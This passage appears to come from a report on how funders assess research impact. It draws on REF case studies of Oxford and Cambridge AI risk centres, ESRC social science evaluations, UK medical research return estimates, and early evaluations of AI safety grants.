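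The best testimony is probably from Cora Govett, the civil servant who led the team that set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and had no obvious reason to flatter a Cambridge research centre. Govett wrote that Stephen Cave, the Leverhulme Centre's executive director, gave "critical help" in establishing the need for the new body and "heavily shaped" its early programme. Cambridge admits that the Leverhulme Centre was one of many organisations lobbying for such a body, which makes the rest of the claim easier to believe. This is instrumental use, though of Cave's advice more than of any paper.

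The Nuffield case is also instrumental, with a clearer link to research. The foundation was setting up the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the ethics of data and AI, and commissioned a report from the Leverhulme Centre to help define the institute's role. The foundation's chief executive testified that the report's conclusions now appear in the institute's mission and strategy. A foundation that commissions advice is likely to use it and speak well of it. Because Nuffield both funded and used the report, it could compare the report with the institute's strategy and judge what its money had bought.

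Cambridge claims that its Leverhulme Centre influenced OpenAI, but cites no testimony to support this. In February 2018 the centre hosted a workshop that OpenAI staff attended, and in April OpenAI's Charter warned against competitive races to build AI. Cambridge offers the Charter itself as evidence because it echoes what the centre's researchers had written. Bostrom had discussed such races in *Superintelligence* four years earlier, so Oxford could make the same claim with equal justification.

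A university preparing a REF submission naturally chooses friendly witnesses. A funder that pays for its own assessment can choose people who saw the decision made but belonged to neither side, such as the clerks who drafted the Commons committee's report or OpenAI employees who argued for releasing GPT-2. It could also ask Govett's team which advisers had helped most before revealing whose work it was assessing.

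### What grades did they get?

The REF publishes only the combined impact profile of each submission. The results for philosophy, in the REF's *Unit of assessment 30*, are:

| Grade | Oxford | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Four stars | 43.8% | 66.7% |
| Three stars | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| Two stars | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| One star | 0% | 0% |
| Unclassified | 12.5% | 0% |

The University of Cambridge's *Success in REF 2021* reports that the university submitted six case studies and that four of them got four stars, but it does not identify the four. If the CSER and Leverhulme studies were a random pair from the six, there would be a 40 per cent chance that both got four stars and about a 7 per cent chance that neither did.

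A department of Oxford's size had to submit eight case studies, so each accounts for 12.5 per cent of the profile. Exactly one of the eight was unclassified. The other percentages do not all divide evenly by 12.5, which means that the panel split some case studies between neighbouring grades. Nobody can tell from the profile whether FHI's case study was unclassified, top-rated or somewhere in between.

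Comparing the universities does not help either, because Cambridge's better profile might reflect its work on AI or its other four case studies, some of which covered subjects as distant from AI as civil partnerships and wellbeing in public policy. An AI safety funder therefore could not use REF grades as a second opinion on its own grants.

### Looking back from 2026

Of the impacts in the case studies, the growth in philanthropic funding has lasted best. Manifund counted $409 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone, more than three times what Oxford counted for 2015 to 2020. *Superintelligence* probably deserves a smaller share of the credit for the later money, because AI systems have since become powerful enough to be a sufficient reason for donors to give.

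The policy effects have fared less well. The government renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2024 and gave it a narrower role, while the Ada Lovelace Institute kept its name and purpose. Lord Bird's bill ran out of time in Parliament in 2022. Someone grading CSER in 2020 had good reason to count the bill as a promising development, but would have given a lower score two years later.

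After 2019, OpenAI became much more secretive. It offered GPT-3 only through a controlled service in 2020, and it withheld almost all technical detail when it announced GPT-4 in 2023, citing both competition and safety. If *Malicious Use* helped to make such withholding respectable, its influence has lasted, but withholding also protects a company's commercial position and keeps outside researchers from checking its models. A case study would count the lasting influence as impact but has no place to record these other effects.

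The UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up a government institute to test advanced models. Both came nearly three years after the REF window closed and dealt with risks that these centres had studied for a decade. The 2029 exercise will cover that period, and *Superintelligence* and *Malicious Use* remain eligible as underpinning research. Oxford and Cambridge could each claim to have contributed to the summit.

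Oxford would be making that claim for an institute it no longer has. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reports on its website that the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, the last year covered by the case study Oxford submitted under philosophy. Open Philanthropy had asked in 2017 what new staff FHI had hired and what they had produced, but by the time the panel graded its impact, FHI could no longer hire anyone. Its governance centre left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, according to Anthony's newspaper article *'Eugenics on steroids'*, which called its legacy "toxic and contested".

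## Social science: tracing influence that has no single moment of use

Oxford and Cambridge could point to a committee report or a delayed release and argue about who had caused it. Much research on society and policy has no single event like this to point to. Officials pick it up over years, from several people, and afterwards cannot say which study changed their minds. Carol Weiss called this "knowledge creep". Research on AI governance probably exerts much of its influence this way.

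The UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) paid for two evaluations that tried to trace such influence. One covered Future of Work, a £4 million programme that began in 1998 and had 27 projects on paid and unpaid work. The other covered 134 psychology grants.

### Carrying Payback over to social science

*Assessing policy and practice impacts of social science research* (Klautzer, Hanney and colleagues, 2011) summarises the Future of Work evaluation, which RAND published in 2007. The evaluation team kept Payback's logic model unchanged but revised its five categories. It replaced health benefits with changes in practice, broadened economic benefits to include social effects and public opinion, and used the word "impacts" instead of "benefits".

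The new word matters because people at work have opposing interests. In medicine, almost everyone agrees that a longer life is an improvement, but a new rule on working hours may help employees at their employer's expense. Opinions about an effect can also change. Penfield, Baker and colleagues give the example of thalidomide in *Assessment, evaluations, and definitions of research impact*. Doctors prescribed it for morning sickness in the 1950s, but it caused birth defects. It later proved useful against some cancers.

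With the revised categories, an assessor can record that research helped persuade OpenAI to withhold GPT-2 without first judging whether OpenAI was right. The funder still has to make that judgment eventually, or it could count a harmful decision as a success.

The category for wider social effects is looser than the rest. Assessors may use media coverage as a stand-in for public opinion, which has the same weakness as Oxford's use of video views. Future of Work projects appeared in 94 national newspaper articles, but that count does not show what readers thought of them. Two researchers in the case studies called the media interest a significant distraction from their work.

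### What the evaluators found

The leaders of 22 of the 27 projects answered a survey, and RAND counted 50 impacts on policy in their replies. The evidence for that count is limited. Eighteen leaders could name organisations whose policies they had affected, 14 could describe particular policies, and only one could point to white papers and other government documents that cited the research.

The team then chose four likely successes, covering six grants, for case studies.

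| Subject of the research | Clearest effect | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers' return to work | The lead researcher took a temporary post in government and contributed to a white paper and a bill on work and families | How much came from the research and how much from her skill with officials |
| Pay in small firms | The Low Pay Commission visited a clothing centre that the team had studied | Whether any policy changed |
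| Workplace change (anonymous at the researchers' request) | An organisation changed its policy on junior staff's workloads | Whether the research caused it, since the claim came from one of the researchers |
| Unions and employers | A House of Lords judgment on unfair dismissal cited the research, and a large employer renegotiated a deal with a union | Whether anyone's working conditions improved as a result |

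For the research on mothers, the money may have mattered less than the introductions that came with it. The psychologist who led the work received two grants, worth about £193,000 together, and thought the project would probably have gone ahead without them. But the programme's contacts helped her reach officials, including at a Whitehall seminar she considered the most important of her talks. In 2003 she moved to the government's Women and Equality Unit.

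Future of Work led to nine such temporary moves into government, and RAND found strong suggestions in the case studies that these had the largest effects on policy. AI safety has similar examples, such as Brundage's move from FHI to OpenAI. A funder can easily observe a move, but will struggle to say how much of what follows resulted from its grant. Once in government, the psychologist commissioned work from at least three other research groups. An assessor would have to decide whether to credit her original grants with the effects of that work too.

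Researchers and officials disagreed about how the findings had reached officials. The programme employed Robert Taylor, a former *Financial Times* journalist, to write seven booklets relating the research to current policy. Officials considered these booklets one of the most important ways to learn about the projects. No project leader ranked the booklets first, and more leaders chose academic publications than any other route. A funder that asks only its grantees how they influence policy could easily fund the wrong activities.

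### Where the method strained

Employment policy had few documents like clinical guidelines, which list the studies they draw on. Researchers had briefed many officials without learning how the briefings were used, and the users RAND interviewed could not name a policy that any single project had changed.

Officials asked RAND not to discuss cases in which research had undermined an existing policy, helped to reverse one or prevented a mistake, and these included some of the more significant effects. An AI company that cancels a release after reading a safety paper has similar reasons to keep quiet. A funder that accepts only public evidence will therefore undervalue some of its best grants, although a grantee could use secrecy as an excuse for having no evidence.

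Project leaders complained both that the evaluation came too early and that it came too late. Employment policy had reversed direction several times in 20 years, so a later government might undo an effect before anyone recorded it. The longer ago a project had ended, the fewer effects its leader reported (a correlation of −0.72), even though older projects had had more time to produce effects. RAND could not tell whether this was because leaders had forgotten some effects or because officials had become more receptive by the time the later projects finished.

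As a remedy, it suggests recording early effects as they happen and returning five to ten years after the research ends. For "hot topics" in policy, it cites earlier advice to evaluate after two years, which seems the better guide for AI. The council's own reporting form fits gradual influence badly. The ESRC's *Reporting Narrative Impact in Researchfish* (2024) accepts that impact occurs at different stages, but grant holders may enter only the year in which the first impacts appeared.

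### Users knew the researcher, not the grant

The psychology evaluation covered grants for ideas that researchers had proposed themselves. Unlike the Future of Work grants, these had no common theme and no staff to promote the results. *Flows of Knowledge, Expertise and Influence* (Meagher, Lyall and Nutley, 2008) describes the method. The evaluators emailed a survey to 109 grant holders, read all the final reports and interviewed 20 people.

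Just over half of the grant holders replied, and 57 per cent of those believed their work had had an impact outside research. That is about 33 people, or 30 per cent of everyone surveyed. As evidence, they usually cited contacts with people in policy or professional practice.

Even though the evaluators had deliberately looked for success stories, the users they interviewed generally knew a researcher's body of work, which spanned several projects and funders, rather than the findings of one ESRC grant. Reed et al. make the same point about research in general. Meagher and colleagues conclude that trying to measure these effects in a standard unit would be "false rigour".

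This is awkward for a funder that compares individual grants. If an official trusts a researcher because of ten years of good work, the latest grant will look influential although earlier funders paid for most of the work that earned that trust. A newcomer's first grant may look like a failure even if it is the start of an equally good record. The Royal Society of Edinburgh's *Rethinking Policy Impact* (2022) recommends that funders encourage researchers to work together and add to shared bodies of knowledge, rather than only seek credit for their own team.

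With so few visible effects, the psychology evaluators graded contact with users instead. They placed each project on a five-step scale, based on its final report:

1. an exclusively academic approach
2. recognition that the work might be relevant to users
3. plans to publicise the results to them
4. actual publicity
5. genuine engagement of users during the project

Every grant had a final report, so the evaluators could grade even the projects whose leaders had ignored the survey.

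### Productive interactions

A European project called SIAMPI made such contacts the main object of assessment. Spaapen and van Drooge (2011), in *Introducing 'productive interactions' in social impact assessment*, set out its central idea. A productive interaction is an exchange of knowledge between researchers and other people that changes someone's behaviour. CSID's *Research Impact Assessment*, an overview from a research centre at the University of North Texas, lists three kinds of contact:

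- *direct*, such as a meeting between a researcher and an official
- *indirect*, through something like an article, a conference paper or a poster
- *financial or material*, such as funding or shared equipment

Assessors interview researchers and the people those researchers deal with, then describe their exchanges and what each side did next. Some related Dutch methods turn the results into scores. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe one from pharmaceutical sciences with 15 benchmarks, five each for science, industry and policy, scored on a five-point scale. Another, tried on 19 research groups at Leiden University Medical Center, combined 23 indicators into a weighted total. CSID objects that numbers alone cannot show how good the contacts were or what came of them.

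Molas Gallart and Tang, in *Tracing "productive interactions" to identify social impacts*, applied SIAMPI to a Welsh university research centre to see how its social science supported local businesses. They used one questionnaire for researchers and another for the people who dealt with them. They found a network of contacts, most of which a citation search would have missed, and few, if any, cases in which a piece of research led directly to an effect.

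Molas Gallart and Tang argue that studying interactions deals effectively with the problem of attribution. It helps mainly by replacing a hard question with an easier one. An assessor can establish that a researcher advised a firm and that the firm changed its plans, but whether the firm then did better also depends on its managers, customers and other advisers.

### Should a funder grade early contacts?

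The main argument for grading contacts is that they happen early and both sides can confirm them. Graham and Hanney note that assessors can consider interactions sooner than effects. Penfield and colleagues add that recording interactions takes less work than tracing the whole route from research to impact.

Contacts also give grantees something to act on. Kok and Schuit (2012) illustrate this in *Contribution mapping* with Edward Jenner's study of cowpox vaccination in the 1790s. They write that tracing the eradication of smallpox in 1977 back to that study, even if possible, would not show what Jenner could have done to get his results used more.

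But a meeting with policymakers may have no effect on policy. Future of Work projects that involved policymakers in their design reported 14 impacts on policy, while the other projects reported seven. However, most projects had involved them, and the difference per project was not statistically significant. The survey covered only 22 projects, so it does not rule out a benefit from involving policymakers.

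Contacts with officials can also become weaker evidence of influence if funders reward grantees for arranging them. Suppose that 30 per cent of a funder's policy grants eventually have an effect, and that 80 per cent of those grants lead to a meeting with officials in their first year, compared with 50 per cent of the others. A funder that hears of a meeting should then raise its estimate of an eventual effect from 30 to 41 per cent, and lower it to 15 per cent if it hears of none. If the funder begins to reward meetings, all the effective grantees and 90 per cent of the others might arrange one. A meeting would then raise the funder's estimate only from 30 to 32 per cent.

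Supporters of the approach can reply that an empty meeting does not count. Burghardt (2022), in *Productive interactions/SIAMPI*, explains that an interaction is productive when it leads people to try to apply the research to a social goal. This answers the objection but loses much of the approach's speed, because people may not try until years after the meeting, and until then nobody knows whether it was productive.

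A funder could do better by looking for contacts to which the user contributed something. Acas, the British employment conciliation service, helped one Future of Work team find firms to study. Three members of another project's advisory group gave researchers access to their own organisations. People seldom give such help to research that doesn't interest them. The user's motive still matters, though. Corporate sponsors gave the project on mothers £10,000 in nappy vouchers to reward survey participants, but this was little evidence that the sponsors meant to use the findings.

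Spaapen and van Drooge respond by making learning, rather than judging, the main purpose of the assessment. Grantees have less reason to stage meetings if no money depends on them. Penfield and colleagues describe SIAMPI as a learning tool that is less suitable for justifying funding. But a foundation that ignored these records when deciding on renewals would lose the early grade that made the approach attractive.

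None of these replies addresses contacts that do harm. CSID points out that influence often runs in both directions and can have negative consequences. An AI safety team that depends on a company for access to its models may become reluctant to criticise the company. A scale based on contact with users would still show that team improving every year.

### Describing a part without assigning a share

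Kok and Schuit developed contribution mapping to describe the part a health research project played without dividing up the credit. The assessor splits the project's history into three phases: planning the research, producing the findings and getting them used. For each phase, the assessor lists the outsiders who dealt with the team and identifies those best able to act on the results. The assessor then records new skills and habits among all these people, publications and other products, uses of the findings by people linked to the project and, more tentatively, uses by people with no link to it. Researchers give their account first, likely users give theirs, and both comment on the draft. If they cannot agree, the assessor records both versions. A map of the *Malicious Use* report would have shown that OpenAI staff were both authors and users, which Cambridge's case study left out, but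 not whether OpenAI would have delayed GPT-2 anyway. Kok and Schuit also accept that the method mostly cannot trace distant effects, such as better health for patients.

### What a funder could record in the first year

RAND recommends telling researchers at the start that an evaluation will follow and giving them a way to note early effects. For the imaginary $500,000 grant to build a test for hidden abilities in AI models, a first-year record might look like this:

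| What to record | Example | What the funder still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Likely users and their current practice | The checks that three AI companies run before a release | Which checks they would have added anyway |
| Direct contact | A company's safety lead asks for a second meeting | Whether the interest will survive a tight release date |
| Indirect contact | Engineers say they have run the team's code | Who else has used it without telling the team |
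| Financial or material contact | A company gives access to an unreleased model | Whether it wants the test or the good publicity |
| Changes to the research | The team shortens the test after a company's comments | Whether the test is now better or only more convenient |
| Moves | A team member joins a company's safety staff | What that person would have done otherwise |

The entry on current practice is probably the most valuable, because it is the hardest to reconstruct later. Officials RAND interviewed struggled to remember the specifics of the research, and would have found it even harder to recall what they had believed before it. A dated record would at least let a later assessor see what had changed since the grant began.

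Telephone calls would suit this better than a form. RAND designed its online survey to take 30 to 40 minutes, but only six of the 22 project leaders finished it in under 40. Interviews took researchers about as long, irritated them less and produced more information, but they took far more of the evaluators' time. The funder should call the companies as well as the grantee, and ask what they have done with the test before asking what they think of it.

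Even a full record would not show whether the test works. Companies could adopt a test that misses the abilities it was meant to detect, lend engineers to improve it, and release dangerous models with more confidence than before. In the first year, the table would have the same entries as for a test that worked.

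## What UK medical research returned, and how long it took

A group of economists has tried to measure whether UK medical research did any good in the end, which records of early contacts cannot show. They counted the years of healthy life that patients gained from research-based treatments, put a price on those years, and compared the total with earlier spending on research. Their first study, *Medical Research: What's it Worth?* (2008), estimated that public and charitable spending on cardiovascular research had earned a return of 9 per cent a year from better health alone.

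That figure covers a whole field over decades, so it can't help a funder choose between two grants. But the calculation shows what a funder would need to know to calculate the return on AI safety grants, and how much that return depends on when the benefits arrive.

### Putting a price on cardiovascular research

The Health Economics Research Group at Brunel University carried out the 2008 study with RAND Europe and the Office of Health Economics. Glover, Buxton and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research*, describe the method, which they later applied to cancer:

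1. List the treatments and preventive measures that produced most of the health gain, and estimate how many people received each one every year.
2. Multiply those numbers by the average health gain per person.
3. Put a price on the total gain and subtract what the National Health Service (NHS) spent to deliver it.
4. Credit part of what remains to UK research.
5. Compare that part with what UK public bodies and charities had spent on research some years earlier.

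A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), the unit of health gain, is one year of life in full health. A year in poorer health counts as a fraction of a QALY, so four extra years at three-quarters of full health make three QALYs. The team valued each QALY at £25,000, the middle of the range normally accepted by NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments. A treatment that gave a patient three QALYs and cost the NHS £30,000 would have a net benefit of £45,000.

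To estimate the share due to UK research, the team looked at the papers that British clinical guidelines cite. About 17 per cent came from the UK, so the team credited UK research with 17 per cent of the net benefit. It also used the guidelines to help estimate the delay between spending and health gain, which by coincidence was 17 years.

Counting citations is a crude way to divide credit, because it gives a decisive trial the same weight as a background reference. It also doesn't show what would have happened without the research. Glover and colleagues accept that some or even all of the cancer treatments they studied might have reached British patients without any UK research, though probably later or on a smaller scale.

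The last step produces the *internal rate of return*, which is the yearly interest rate r that solves

Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ = 0

where Bₜ is the benefit in year t, Cₜ is the research spending in year t, and Σ means adding up over all the years. Dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ makes later sums count for less. For cardiovascular research r came to 9 per cent, well above the 3.5 per cent that the UK government requires of its investments. The team added an estimated 30 per cent for gains to the wider economy. Together these made each pound of research spending equivalent to an income of 39p a year for ever.

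### What a delay costs

If a grant produces a single benefit after n years, the formula reduces to B = C × (1 + r)ⁿ. To earn 9 per cent a year, a £1 million grant must produce a benefit worth £1.3 million after three years or £4.3 million after 17.

The same benefit therefore earns a much higher return if it comes sooner. When the cardiovascular team tried a delay of 10 years instead of 17, the return rose from 9 to 13 per cent, and with 25 years it fell to 6 per cent, as Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, report. The cancer study tested more of its assumptions, one at a time:

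| Assumption | Main estimate | Alternative | Return (main estimate 10.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 15 years | 10 years | 14.6% |
| | | 20 years | 7.4% |
| Share credited to UK research | 17% | 10% | 6.1% |
| | | 25% | 13.0% |
| Value of a QALY | £25,000 | £20,000 | 8.0% |
| | | £70,000 | 18.9% |
| Benefit from less smoking | included | left out | 2.4% |

Cutting the credited share from 17 to 10 per cent removes 41 per cent of the benefit, but the return falls by only four percentage points because the loss is spread over 15 years of compound interest. A mistake about credit changes the annual return far more over a short period. Suppose a funder believes a grant earned 9 per cent a year, then learns that it deserved only half the credit. The true return is still 4.6 per cent a year if the benefit took 17 years to arrive, but if it took three years, the funder lost about 13 per cent a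 year.

An AI safety funder that expects quick results would therefore need a much better estimate of its share of the credit than the medical economists had.

### Cancer, smoking and arthritis

The cancer study covered seven areas of treatment, screening and prevention. Between 1991 and 2010, these areas produced 5.9 million QALYs, with a net benefit of £124 billion. Reduced smoking accounted for 65 per cent of that benefit, cervical screening for 24 per cent and breast cancer treatment for 10 per cent. The other four areas together contributed little more than 1 per cent. If the team had valued a QALY at £20,000, three of them would have cost the NHS more than their benefits were worth.

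If the gains from reduced smoking are excluded, the return on two decades of cancer research falls below the government's 3.5 per cent threshold. Glover and colleagues call excluding them unrealistic, because they find it implausible that people would have changed their habits without evidence of the harm. But taxes and laws also reduced smoking, and the study leaves out what those measures cost outside the NHS. It also counts only one benefit of reduced smoking, the prevention of lung cancer deaths.

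Smoking could have inflated the results for cancer and heart disease, so the team next chose a field where smoking matters little. Glover, Montague and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research*, examined arthritis, back pain, osteoporosis and related conditions. UK funders spent £1.4 billion on this research between 1978 and 1997. Treatments from 1994 to 2013 produced 871,000 QALYs and a net benefit of £16 billion, and the team credited 30 per cent of that benefit to UK research. With a delay of 16 years between spending and health benefits, the return was 7 per cent.

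So a reasonable return does not require a success as large as the discovery that smoking causes lung cancer. But the agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would have been, because the studies share a method, several researchers and the price of a QALY.

All three returns are also averages over money spent decades ago, and a high average could come from a few early discoveries that can't be repeated. Spending on cancer research nearly doubled after 2000, and Glover and colleagues warn that the benefits will have to grow by a similar amount to keep the return at 10 per cent. A foundation deciding whether to add $10 million to AI safety would want to know what that extra money would achieve, which an average doesn't show.

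### Gains to the wider economy

Most of the 39 per cent total for cardiovascular research came from wider economic gains, for which the evidence was thinnest. The team took its 30 per cent figure for these gains from a small, mostly American literature, in which estimates ranged from 20 to 67 per cent. Later work by Sussex and colleagues, summarised in *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom*, put the figure at 15 to 18 per cent. They found that each extra pound of public research spending was associated with another 83p to £1.07 of private research spending, 44 per cent of it within a year.

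Using the lower figure reduced the yearly return on a pound to about 25p, the number King's College London's *Medical research* now gives for the whole series. The headline return fell by more than a third because economists had replaced one estimate with another.

An AI safety funder might count some of these gains as harms. If its research makes AI models more profitable, companies may invest more and build models with dangerous abilities sooner.

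More recent British figures measure different things. *The value of non-commercial clinical research*, which Frontier Economics produced for Wellcome and the Association of Medical Research Charities, finds that clinical research funded by charities and public bodies contributed £72.7 billion to the economy between 2014 and 2024. The Health Research Authority, the regulator, welcomed the result in *Our response to a new report* (2025). The figure is gross value added, which is the value of output minus the goods and services used to produce it. Comparing it with 9 per cent a year would also require knowing what the research cost and when each sum arrived. A UK government analysis of public research spending cites an average return of 20 per cent a year from a review of 63 studies, but that is the return firms earn on their own research.

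### Why published returns disagree

Glover and colleagues compare several earlier attempts to value medical research. The economist Selma Mushkin published one for the United States in 1979, and Access Economics produced a series for Australia.

| Study | Share of health gain credited | Delay | Treatment costs subtracted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushkin, 1979 | 20–30% to research | 10 years | No | 47% a year |
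| Access Economics, 2003 | 50% to research, 2.5% of that to Australia | None | No | Benefits 2.40 times costs |
| Access Economics, 2008 | 50% to research, 3.04% of that to Australia | 40 years | No | Benefits 2.17 times costs |
| UK cardiovascular study, 2008 | 17% of the gain from chosen treatments to UK research | 17 years | Yes | 9% a year from health |

Access Economics increased its assumed delay from zero to 40 years, and its estimated return hardly changed. But it had also raised the value of a year of life and Australia's share of the credit, which both increase the return. A reader who saw only the two ratios might wrongly conclude that the estimate was robust.

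The Australian reports acknowledged that they had no evidence for the 50 per cent share. Yazdizadeh, Majdzadeh and Salmasian (2010), in *Systematic review of methods for evaluating healthcare research economic impact*, found that one report had tested values from 30 to 70 per cent. The estimated benefit is proportional to the share, so it is more than twice as large at 70 per cent as at 30 per cent.

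The UK team avoided this guess by starting from individual treatments, but that approach has its own problems. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe an American study of 28 large trials of treatments for neurological conditions, which found a return of 46 per cent a year. Its researchers had usable data for only eight of the trials, and they assumed that the trials had caused every later change in how doctors used the treatments.

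The estimated return also depends on the monetary value placed on health. The American and Australian studies mostly used what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, which gives a much higher figure than the NHS's £25,000. In the cancer study, raising the value to £70,000 almost doubled the return.

Estimates disagree partly because they are made for different purposes. United for Medical Research, a US advocacy group, credits federal health research with $822 billion of economic activity and 3.7 million jobs over ten years. Such totals help in a campaign for more funding, but they are poor evidence that research was the best use of the money, because other spending, such as building roads, also creates jobs. Graham and Hanney report that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders are now paying for a set of studies on the return to research and development. The funders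 hope that researchers who work together will "converge on more trustworthy estimates".

More careful work could settle whether to subtract treatment costs, but it is less likely to settle what a year of life is worth, because that is partly a moral question.

### Where the 17-year figure comes from

Articles on medical research often state that findings take an average of 17 years to reach patients. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that three well-known sources for the 17-year figure measured different things.

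Balas and Boren reached 17 years by adding up stages that other researchers had timed separately. One stage took 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that using the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues traced citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborn babies. Wratschko's figure was the time from discovering a drug to selling it, for which the review lists a range of 10 to 17 years. *How long does biomedical research take* points out that the apparent agreement hides a lot of variation, and that few people have studied which part of the process takes longest.

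The delay varies widely even within one branch of medicine. In research on newborns, artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, took 13 years, while intravenous feeding took 21. For mental health research, the 2008 team estimated an average delay of 12 years, compared with 17 for heart disease.

Some delays protect patients, because trials take time but identify treatments that don't work. Morris and colleagues report that clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supported them. Meanwhile, doctors had been giving heart attack patients lidocaine preventively for 25 years without evidence that it worked. An assessor who measured only the speed of adoption would have rated lidocaine above the clot-dissolving drugs.

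In one review, clinical trials with negative or inconclusive results took six to eight years to be published, compared with four to five years for trials with positive results. A funder that assesses its grants early will therefore tend to see its successes before its failures.

Research can reach patients faster in an emergency. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines why a vaccine might take 17 months rather than 17 years. British patients received the first approved doses in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But the vaccines drew on decades of earlier research, so the length of the delay depends on when the assessor starts counting.

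AI safety research doesn't have to go through clinical trials, and most papers are free online as soon as they are finished. OpenAI held back GPT-2 about a year after the *Malicious Use* report, and the first international summit on AI safety came nine years after *Superintelligence*. A funder could measure typical delays as the medical economists did, by averaging the ages of the papers cited in safety policies that companies and governments published this year. This would miss uncited influence, but it would be better than using the delay measured in medicine.

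### How long to wait before grading

Yazdizadeh and colleagues found no consensus on when to assess economic benefits, though some researchers had proposed three to five years. Graham and Hanney cite similar advice from Abudu and colleagues to wait at least three years.

An assessment after three years can find papers, follow-on funding and some early users. The medical evidence suggests that three years is far too short for most final benefits to appear, and the REF accepts gaps of more than 20 years between research and impact. The cancer economists would have found almost none of the £124 billion they counted if they had stopped after three years.

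AI safety funders may not have much longer than that. "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Sentinel, another forecasting group, now expects superhuman AI in about 2028.

If a funder made a grant in December 2026 and waited three years to grade it, the grade would come in December 2029. A benefit that took 17 years would arrive in 2043. If these forecasts are right, AI systems will do much of the research by the end of 2029, and a lesson about which human teams to fund may be worth little.

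Suppose each year brings a 25 per cent chance that safety work stops being able to change the outcome, because a disaster has happened or AI systems have taken over the work. A benefit due in three years then has a 42 per cent chance of arriving in time. A benefit due in 17 years has a less than 1 per cent chance, so it would have to be about 56 times as large to be worth the same as the earlier one. On these assumptions, a funder should ignore late benefits almost entirely.

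### The case for patient work

That calculation assumes the danger is the same every year, however long the world has survived. A funder might instead think there is an 80 per cent chance that only the next three years matter and a 20 per cent chance that AI develops much more slowly than forecasters expect. A benefit due in 17 years would then keep a fifth of its value. It is reasonable to doubt the forecasts, since both groups have recently moved their dates by a year or more.

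Slow work can also become useful suddenly, as the earlier vaccine research did. If researchers spend 2027 defining a problem precisely, AI systems may later be able to solve it in a week, so AI could shorten the delay before research becomes useful as well as the time available. Some questions will remain after AI overtakes human researchers, such as how governments should control AI systems and who may use them. Work on a treaty could also give other projects the extra time they need.

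Research on smoking shows why not all research should be judged by quick results. Glover and colleagues think the government probably needed several decades of evidence, especially on the harm to non-smokers, before it could pass laws despite strong resistance. Anyone who graded the early studies after three years would have recorded little change in behaviour and might have recommended stopping the research.

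These arguments justify keeping some work that takes years to show results in a portfolio, but a funder still has to grade that work before the results are in. To do this, it has to rely on early signs of use, expert opinion, and forecasts made when it approved the grant. It can also assess its old grants now. Open Philanthropy has funded work on AI risk since 2015, so its earliest grants have had 11 years to show effects. The field has changed so much since then that those results may be a poor guide, but they are available before the next round of decisions.

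### No agreed unit of final benefit

The medical economists could add up the benefits of screening, surgery and drugs because they could measure all of them in QALYs. Trials show how much longer or better patients live than on the previous treatment, and NICE's range gives a monetary value for each QALY.

AI safety has no equivalent, partly because nobody can observe a catastrophe that the work prevented. People also disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and how much weight to give future generations. Some grants aim at different harms, such as surveillance or the concentration of power, which are hard to measure in deaths.

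One proposed unit is the "microdoom", a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an existential catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, each of whom would otherwise have had 40 healthy years, preventing one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average, or 320,000 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, that is worth £8 billion, without counting future generations.

At that price, a £500,000 grant pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 16 billion. Nobody could detect a change that small, or rule out that the grant *raised* the probability by the same amount. Almost any plausible grant passes this test, so the calculation can't be used to distinguish good grants from bad ones, though it may help persuade a donor that the field deserves money.

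Other people use a unit closer to what they can observe. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, compared its training programmes in "quality-adjusted research years". One unit is a year's work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, adjusted for talent, the usefulness of the topic and how soon the work happens. A funder can check part of this, such as whether a former student is still doing research, but the usefulness of each topic is the assessor's own judgement. If the assessor decides that one line of research is ten times as valuable as another, a programme that trains people for it needs only a tenth as many graduates to get the same score.

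## How AI safety funders have graded their own grants

There is no agreed unit of benefit, so people who grade AI safety grants have compared results with expectations, counted the researchers a training programme produced, or asked experts for their opinion. Few of these evaluations are public. Three give enough detail for other funders to learn from them: an outsider's review of 23 grants, one funder's scoring of 743 predictions made by its staff, and an assessment of a training programme called AI Safety Camp.

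### Twenty-three grants, judged from public information

The Long-Term Future Fund, now called the Transformative AI Fund, makes many small grants to individuals. Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had become of 23 grants from two of its early rounds. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, followed up on some of them, and sorted the grants by how the results compared with expectations:

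| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 per cent) met or beat expectations, and they account for 41 per cent of the money. Among the 17 grants for which Sempere found enough information, the success rate was 65 per cent. The true rate for all 23 could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if the other six all failed, to 74 per cent, if they all succeeded. Sempere gives a rate of 30 to 40 per cent but doesn't show how he calculated it.

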